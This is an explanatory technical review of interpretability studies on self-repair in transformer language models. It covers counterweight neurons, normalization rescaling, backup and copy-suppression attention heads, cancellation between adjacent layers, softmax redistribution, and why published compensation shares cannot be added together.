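Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later unit contributes at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose. If the verdict margin fell, the unit had been supporting the correct answer, and if it rose, the unit had been opposing it. This method measures the unit's total effect, including any influence through later components, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects.

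For doses between +1 and −1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

"Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. The slope measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this unit. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

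The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B is neuron 13,033 in layer 27, with an own value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the fitted line, it lowers the correct answer's margin by 2.95 logits in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core's signal is removed, and by 0.63 when the signal is inverted. The neuron therefore restores 1.16 logits to the margin when the signal is removed, even though it opposes the correct answer at all three doses.

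If the neuron switched on in response to damage, its contribution would instead stay near −2.95 as the signal weakened, then rise once the signal fell below some level. On a straight line, the first small reduction in the signal has the same effect as an equal reduction later. The neuron is already responding at a dose of +½, when half the signal remains and the model still answers correctly.

The experiment's design makes this evidence somewhat weaker than it looks. The dose changes the core on both statements, in opposite directions, and the measured contribution depends on the difference between the unit's two activations. Take the core neuron with activations of 3 and 1 again, and a later unit that is silent until the core exceeds 2 and then rises one for one:

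| Dose | Core on statement | Core on partner | Unit on statement | Unit on partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +½ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The difference is perfectly linear even though the unit has a sharp threshold. The line would bend if the threshold were well away from the midpoint or if a backup contributed only when the signal was missing, but a check for linearity would miss a threshold at the midpoint.

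Ahmad and colleagues also tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, this time taking the replacement values from the unmodified model, so the two sides no longer mirrored each other. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach still responded reliably and almost linearly, all with negative slopes.

### Which units follow the law

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the weights alone, before changing any dose. They looked for units whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false", "fake" and "wrong". Most were single MLP neurons. The rest were single output channels of attention heads, or combinations of channels or neurons taken from the weight matrices.

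They found 81 such units that come after a core neuron and can therefore respond to it:

| Model | Reachable units | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
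| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | | |

Of the 52 counterweights, 35 are MLP neurons and 16 belong to attention heads.

To compute the held-out R², the researchers fitted each line to the results at +1, 0 and −1, then ran doses of +½ and −½ and measured how much of the variation the lines predicted. The lines predicted most of it, but parabolas through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the responses curve slightly. The researchers accept that the test shows the responses are smooth but doesn't establish that they are linear. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines.

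"Counterweight" describes how a unit responds to the core, not whether it opposes the correct answer overall. For example, one Mistral neuron has an own value of +0.25 and a slope of −0.05, so it supports the correct answer in the intact model and supports it slightly more without the core's signal.

Most of what these units do also doesn't depend on the core. Among the 47 units with a clearly measurable contribution in the intact model, the core accounted for a median of 39 percent of that contribution. The Qwen neuron above is typical, since it keeps about three fifths of its opposition after the core's signal is removed. Units like this seem to respond to evidence about truth from many sources, including the core. They existed before the ablation, but they don't seem to be specific to the component that the researcher removed.

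The last column of the table compares the size of each slope with a measurement that requires no prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely a core neuron's output vector lines up with a later unit's input weights, relative to random units in the same layer. Closely aligned units tended to have larger slopes. As a control, they checked 16 units that come before or alongside the core and so can't receive its output. Thirteen of these had smaller slopes than expected from their alignment.

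Alignment doesn't indicate the slope's sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as well with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model as with the unit's slope, so it may partly identify units that matter for the verdict in general. Even so, a response created by the ablation would be unlikely to correlate with weights that the ablation didn't change.

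### How much of the lost verdict comes back

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same interventions on the base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The same units responded, so the coupling must come from pretraining. They also report the share of the lost margin that the opposing units restored:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
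| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

They give no such share for Llama. The ranges cover doses from −1 to −7, so no figure is for a dose of 0, which is the closest equivalent to deleting the signal.

The researchers don't give a formula for these shares, but their results for individual units suggest that the shares are averages per unit, not totals. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, a dose of −1 lowers the margin by 5.12 logits, summed over true and false statements. The 12 units that had opposed the verdict raise their contributions by 5.10 logits in total. Dividing 5.10 by 5.12 gives almost 100 percent, far above the reported range. Dividing that result by 11, the number of units that oppose the verdict in both versions of Gemma, gives 9 percent. The same calculation at −7 gives 6 percent, so the two results match the ends of the reported range.

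The total change across the opposing units matters more for self-repair than the change in any single unit, because all the units act at once. At a dose of −1, this total is about 100 percent of the lost margin in Gemma, 73 percent in Qwen, 55 percent in Mistral and roughly 10 percent in Llama.

These totals also count some influence twice, because a unit's total effect includes what it does through later units. The denominator is another problem, because it is the loss that remains after compensation. If Gemma's units really restored 5.1 logits and another 5.1 were still missing, the original loss would have been 10.2, and the units would have repaired half of it.

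Much of Gemma's total comes from one neuron in layer 38, whose output raises the logit of "wrong". Ahmad and colleagues calculate that at a dose of −1 this neuron restores 17 percent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 percent on false ones, counting only the support it gives at that dose. But the neuron already opposed the correct answer before the intervention, and ending that opposition also restores some of the margin. The self-repair formula counts the whole change, which gives 69 percent on true statements and 55 percent on false ones.

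A few counterweights can account for much of the compensation in one model and very little in another. Llama's strongest counterweight has a slope of −0.03, compared with −1.16 in Qwen. Given that difference, no single figure for the share of self-repair that comes from neurons is likely to hold across models.

### The normalization audit

Since rescaling changes every later unit's effect on the logits, it could produce the counterweights' response. To check this, Ahmad and colleagues recorded the final normalization scale in Llama, Gemma and Qwen on 50 pairs per model. The scale ratio was between 0.99 and 1.08 at a dose of −1 and between 0.89 and 1.16 at the larger doses.

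They then took one prominent counterweight per model and calculated how much of its change the ratio could explain. Across 12 comparisons, covering true and false statements at two doses each, the ratio could never explain more than 4.5 percent. In six of them, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. At a dose of −1, where the core neurons still have realistic activations, the ratio could explain at most 0.6 percent. Several units also switched from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause.

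This rules out rescaling as the cause of these units' responses. It doesn't measure how much of the overall output rescaling restores, which is what Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 percent refers to. Rescaling acts on everything left in the residual stream, so it can matter for the final logits while barely affecting any single unit.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of this second quantity. On false statements in Gemma, the ratio at −1 was 1.08 and the remaining margin was 2.80 logits. Without rescaling, the margin would have been about 2.59, so rescaling restored 0.21 logits, or about 8 percent of the loss. This estimate ignores a cap that Gemma applies to its logits. On true statements in Llama, the same calculation gives between 1 and 2 percent. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the ratio was slightly below 1, so rescaling slightly increased the loss.

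These shares are still well below 30 percent, for two reasons. The verdict margin is a difference between logits, and rescaling affects it less than it affects a single large logit. More importantly, swapping a signal for its opposite need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues say their audit doesn't carry over to deletion, where they would still freeze the scale. Their result is therefore compatible with Rushing and Nanda's.

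### How far the claim extends

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is due solely to counterweights, whose opposition exists before any ablation. They have good evidence that the opposition exists beforehand, but only thin evidence that it explains self-repair in general.

Apart from the test on GPT-2's heads, all the results come from one task and one token position. The task suits the method unusually well because, unlike in ordinary text, each statement has a partner that differs in one detail and the answer is one of two words. The researchers also picked units with readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to the units they selected, not to the models as a whole. They didn't test the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, or the heads those neurons respond to. Both studies describe late neurons that oppose a signal and do so less when it is removed.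 These may be the same phenomenon, but nobody has checked.

The response also occurs under an intervention other than swapping the core. The researchers trained a perturbation that pushes the verdict towards the wrong answer by changing many attention and MLP outputs at once. Of the 31 units they compared, 15 went from opposing the correct answer or being inactive to supporting it, both under each intervention alone and under the two together.

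A component that does nothing in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be an exception, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule this out. Such a component would also be hard to find before the ablation. Gong and colleagues show mathematically that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant one.

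Another graded experiment suggests that both kinds of response can occur together. Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat, opposed the answer less and less, and almost none of their opposition remained after the tenth removal. Meanwhile, the net contribution of backup heads grew.

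The researchers then left the name-copying heads in place but blocked selected later heads from reading their output. The suppression heads again suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to the copied name. The backup heads did not increase their contribution, and some slightly reduced it, so their response to full ablation must depend on something besides the missing direct input. A fixed coupling to the name-copying heads' output therefore seems to describe the suppression heads well but not the backup heads.

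### Opposition between neighbouring layers

The most direct way to find out whether components oppose each other beforehand is to look at an unablated model. Patrawala and colleagues did this over about 100,000 tokens of text and found that adjacent layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

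A cosine of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce in a space of 4,096 dimensions. When the researchers paired outputs of adjacent layers from different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Models learn this opposition during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5 percent of training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent and then grew stronger and spread.

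Normalization may be one cause of the opposition. Each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, without its original length, so a layer might write too much and the next layer would then correct the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the opposition is just as clear in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize each layer's output and so make its size more predictable.

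The opposition also grows and shrinks with how much of the previous layer's output the next layer receives. When Patrawala and colleagues hid that output completely, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers, so the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output. They compare this with self-repair, but warn that such an input never occurs in normal use and that some other repair mechanism could be responsible.

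The next layer opposes some directions in its input and reinforces others. Patrawala and colleagues identified these directions using the layer's Jacobian, a linear approximation of how its output changes when its input changes slightly. They examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance. Many had values near −1, meaning the layer opposed them, and others had values near +0.5, meaning it reinforced them.

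At −1, which is pure erasure, the next layer writes one unit against every unit the previous layer writes. Removing a unit then has no effect further on, because its cancellation disappears too. At +0.5, the next layer adds half a unit for every unit it receives, so removing one unit loses 1.5, which is downstream breakage. A layer can do both at once in different directions, but the self-repair formula would give only the net result. The approximation was accurate to about 5 percent for changes of up to a tenth of the previous layer's output, but an ablation removes the whole output, so the approximation may be less accurate there.

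Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this idea, and a later analysis makes it look less likely. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that adjacent layers also damp vectors unrelated to the current token. In the six models with the strongest cancellation, the next layer damped a random sample of the previous layer's outputs 0.95 to 1.01 times as much as the output for the actual token. If the next layer were removing features that don't fit the context, it should damp the two by different amounts.

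According to *Closed Gates Leak*, most of this damping comes from the gates in the MLP layers. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which first passes through a function that acts as a gate. For negative inputs, the usual gate functions return a small negative number instead of zero, so a closed gate still lets something through. The main results leave out each layer's average output and five dimensions of the stream with unusually large values. With those included, the finding about random vectors held in five of the six models.

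This general damping would still contribute to self-repair. If a layer weakens the previous layer's output, then removing part of that output also removes its damping, and the final loss is smaller than the direct effect suggests. No neuron would need to respond specifically to the removed component or be involved in its function. This opposition would also exist before the ablation, but it would be much less specific than the counterweights in the true-or-false task.

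Opposition between adjacent layers can't be the general cause of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this opposition in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, yet Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested. Gong and colleagues confirmed that backup heads cause part of the repair in GPT-2 small. In models such as Llama and Gemma, the opposition may well add to the compensation, particularly when researchers ablate the early and middle layers, where it is strongest. Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure changes in logits, so how much it adds is unknown.

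## Compensation by attention heads, which neither mechanism covers

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, attention heads do nearly all the compensating. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and measured how much the remaining heads added directly to the answer margin (the correct name's logit minus the other name's). The "everything else" row below is the margin minus the heads' contributions, so it covers the embeddings, MLP layers and biases.

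| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 documented backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Answer margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers had supplied almost the whole margin, yet the margin fell by only 0.28 logits. Other heads made up for 2.28 of the 2.52 logits lost, or about 90 percent. Any changes in individual MLP layers must have largely cancelled out.

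These figures include some rescaling, because each run used its own normalization scale. But even a scale ratio of 1.05 would explain only about 0.11 of the 2.29 logits in the ablated model's margin.

The 90 percent figure comes from one small model and a task that researchers study partly because its backups are so clear. In Gupta and colleagues' results for the same task, self-repair from all sources makes up for only about a third of the removed direct effect in the two largest Pythia models.

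### What the backup heads do

The backup heads already supported the correct name in the intact model, so their response can't be anti-erasure. One of them, L10H6, gave 29 percent of its attention to the correct name but added only 0.07 logits to the margin. Once the name movers were removed, it added 0.21.

The backups also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell at each step when they ablated a backup head. The average drop rose from 0.047 logits with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases resemble the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found for counterweights, although the backups support the answer throughout.

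Gong and colleagues tested whether the margin depends on this response by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had grown, probably because later heads compensated for the frozen backups. The backups therefore replaced 44 percent of the name movers' contribution as measured by the growth in their direct contribution, but only 23 percent as measured by the further fall in the margin.

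The list of eight also doesn't show exactly which heads respond. Wang and colleagues picked heads whose direct effect was large enough after the name movers were removed, whether or not that effect had grown. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced heads' outputs with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Three of the listed heads (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) mattered about as much with the name movers as without them. L9H0 could hardly have responded to their removal, since two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one. Without the name movers, the effect of another listed head, L10H2, on the margin rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and L11H2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

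Meanwhile, heads outside the list contributed slightly more than half of the total response. Some of them had been working against the correct name.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, L10H7, on ordinary text. They found that it mostly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. It does this by attending to the earlier occurrence. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

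McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by deleting everything else the head does. What was left preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's output distribution.

Copy suppression usually helps by correcting mistaken repetition. In the indirect-object task, however, the right answer is a name that has already appeared. When the name movers promote the right answer, "Mary", L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, attend to that name and lower its logit.

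Without the name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 have much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that these two heads receive from the name movers with values from prompts about unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the prompt, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

Copy suppression is the attention counterpart of anti-erasure. After the ablation, an anti-erasure neuron becomes less active, while a copy-suppression head changes where it attends. The head can therefore only respond to tokens already in the text.

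Removing other heads can even switch a head from lowering the margin to raising it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 lowered the margin by 1.25 logits in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 once the name movers were removed. This may be because the head then suppresses the wrong name on some prompts, which widens the margin.

Copy-suppression heads can compensate for each other too. When L10H7 suppresses a token, it weakens the prediction that L11H10 responds to. Removing L10H7 leaves that prediction stronger, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Since L10H7 has a negative direct effect here, the self-repair formula gives this compensation a negative value.

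### What the 39 percent measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 39 percent of self-repair in the indirect-object task. They removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the margin changed. A head's share is its own change divided by the sum of all these changes:

share = (contribution after − contribution before) / (sum of the same difference over all later heads)

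The shares of L10H7 and L11H10 add up to 39 percent of the later heads' net response, not of the direct effect that the name movers lost. The calculation leaves out MLP neurons and the final normalization. This omission probably matters little on this task, since heads supply nearly all of the compensation, but it could matter a great deal on ordinary text.

It is also unclear which heads they removed. The text describes removing all three name movers, but the caption of the relevant plot mentions only those in layer 9, and one of the three is in layer 10.

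The remaining 61 percent comes from other heads, including the backups. The name movers' output makes copy-suppression heads attend more to the copied name, and an analysis of the model's weights suggests that the same output makes backup heads attend less to that name. Removing the name movers therefore reduces suppression and increases copying.

But most backups seem to be held back mainly by something in the name movers' output other than the predicted name. When McDougall and colleagues changed the part of the backups' input that directly promotes the correct name, with the normalization scale frozen, most backups barely responded. For the copy-suppression heads, the predicted name matters but is only part of the signal.

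### Redistribution inside a head

Compensation can also occur within a single head. A head computes a score for each position and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. The weights add up to one, so lowering one score shifts weight to the other positions. Edin and colleagues point out that this hides the importance of a score whenever another heavily weighted position carries similar information.

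For example, suppose two positions hold the same useful content, with a value of 1 each, and a third holds nothing useful. Their scores are 2, 2 and 0.

| | Weight on first | Weight on second | Weight on third | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores present | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| First score removed | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| First two removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first position supplied 0.468 of the output, but removing its score lowers the output by only 0.056, because the softmax moves weight to the second position and so makes up for 88 percent of the loss. The reductions from removing each score separately add up to 0.11, while removing both together reduces the output by 0.94.

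Redistribution helps only if the other position carries similar content. If the second position had a value of −1 instead, the output would start at 0 and fall to −0.881 when the first score was removed. With the other weights held fixed, it would fall only to −0.468.

The same thing happens to gradients. If s is a position's weight and g is the amount by which the logit changes per unit of that weight, then the gradient with respect to the score of position j is

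sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient depends on how much more useful position j is than the others. If we treat the head's output as the logit, each of the first two positions in the example has a g of 1, but the gradient for its score is only about 0.03.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained some, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they tested, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

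This shows that redistribution is common, though the counts depend on thresholds that the researchers chose for convenience. The counts also don't measure how much of the final logit this redistribution protects.

Ablating a whole head replaces its output, so the weights inside that head no longer matter. Later heads can still redistribute their attention if they used the ablated head's output to compute their attention patterns. If this redistribution keeps a later head's output steady, that head's direct effect doesn't change. The self-repair formula then shows less downstream breakage but no repair.

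### Why the shares do not add up

Each of the percentages below describes a different experiment.

| Source of compensation | Study | Components removed | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final normalization | Rushing and Nanda | One head at a time, resample ablation, ordinary text | About 30% | The head's direct effect, clipped on each token and then averaged |
| Copy suppression | McDougall and colleagues | Name movers, indirect-object task | 39% | The later heads' net response |
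| Documented backup heads | Gong and colleagues | Three name movers, zero ablation, indirect-object task | 44% | The direct contribution removed |

The three shares add up to 113 percent, but the sum is meaningless because they are calculated differently. The first row measures a single logit, and the other two measure the margin between two names. The second and third rows describe nearly the same ablation, but their shares are fractions of different quantities. For the same reasons, a sum below 100 percent would not show how much self-repair is unexplained.

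Using one task, one ablation and one denominator would solve only part of the problem, because compensators can stand in for each other. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the correct answer, and two later heads, A and B, can each replace it. Each adds 1 logit if nothing before it has promoted the answer. A comes first, so when the original head is removed, A steps in and B does nothing. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure their shares:

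| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in direct effect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Loss when only this head is frozen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain when only this head is free to respond | 100% | 100% | 200% |

Freezing A does no damage because B replaces it, and freezing B does no damage because A has already performed the task. Edin and colleagues compare the similar problem inside attention to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Preventing only one shot doesn't save the prisoner, so each soldier looks harmless when considered alone.

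The accounting identity that Rushing and Nanda used corresponds to the first row. Its terms add up to the total because they all come from the same ablated run. But it attributes the entire total to A, which would lead a researcher to expect that disabling A would harm the answer, when it would not.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this is a general problem. For any two components or groups of components,

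joint effect = effect of the first + effect of the second + interaction

Larger collections add an interaction term for every possible group of two or more components. For eleven heads, that makes 2,036 terms.

These interactions can be large. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, ablating the three name movers reduced the original margin of 2.57 logits by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction makes up more than half of the joint effect. About half of the margin still remained, which again suggests that the eight documented backups aren't the only heads able to support the answer.

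A group of heads can also appear to help or hurt the correct answer depending on whether other heads are intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the documented indirect-object circuit and lowered the margin by 4.75 logits. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated.

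Even the importance of a single head depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the output of the name mover L9H9 in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29 logits, while inserting L9H9's normal output into a run on a prompt with unrelated names raised it by 2.58.

Ablated components don't interact if everything after them is linear over the relevant range. The nearly straight lines in the graded experiments don't establish this, because researchers varied only one signal or one set of heads at a time. Two signals that are multiplied together interact, but their product still changes linearly when only one of them varies. Attention contains many such products, since a head multiplies the content at each position by a weight that other components influence.

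### Repair of intermediate information

The shares in the table above concern direct effects on logits, so they leave out the repair of information that only later components use.

In the indirect-object circuit, for instance, several early heads detect which name appears twice, and later heads use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. Suppose a researcher removes one of these early heads and another supplies the same information. The removed head had almost no direct effect, and the margin doesn't change, so Δlogit and ΔDE are both close to zero. The formula then gives a self-repair value of about zero, the same as for a head that did nothing, even though the other head compensated completely.

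Freezing possible backups after an ablation can detect this kind of repair, because it measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Gong and colleagues applied this test to early heads in the indirect-object circuit and to heads that continue repeated sequences, to see whether their ranking of backup heads predicted which heads carried the repair. They found a weak positive relationship on average. For these experiments, they reported rank correlations, not the share of the lost information that other heads restored.
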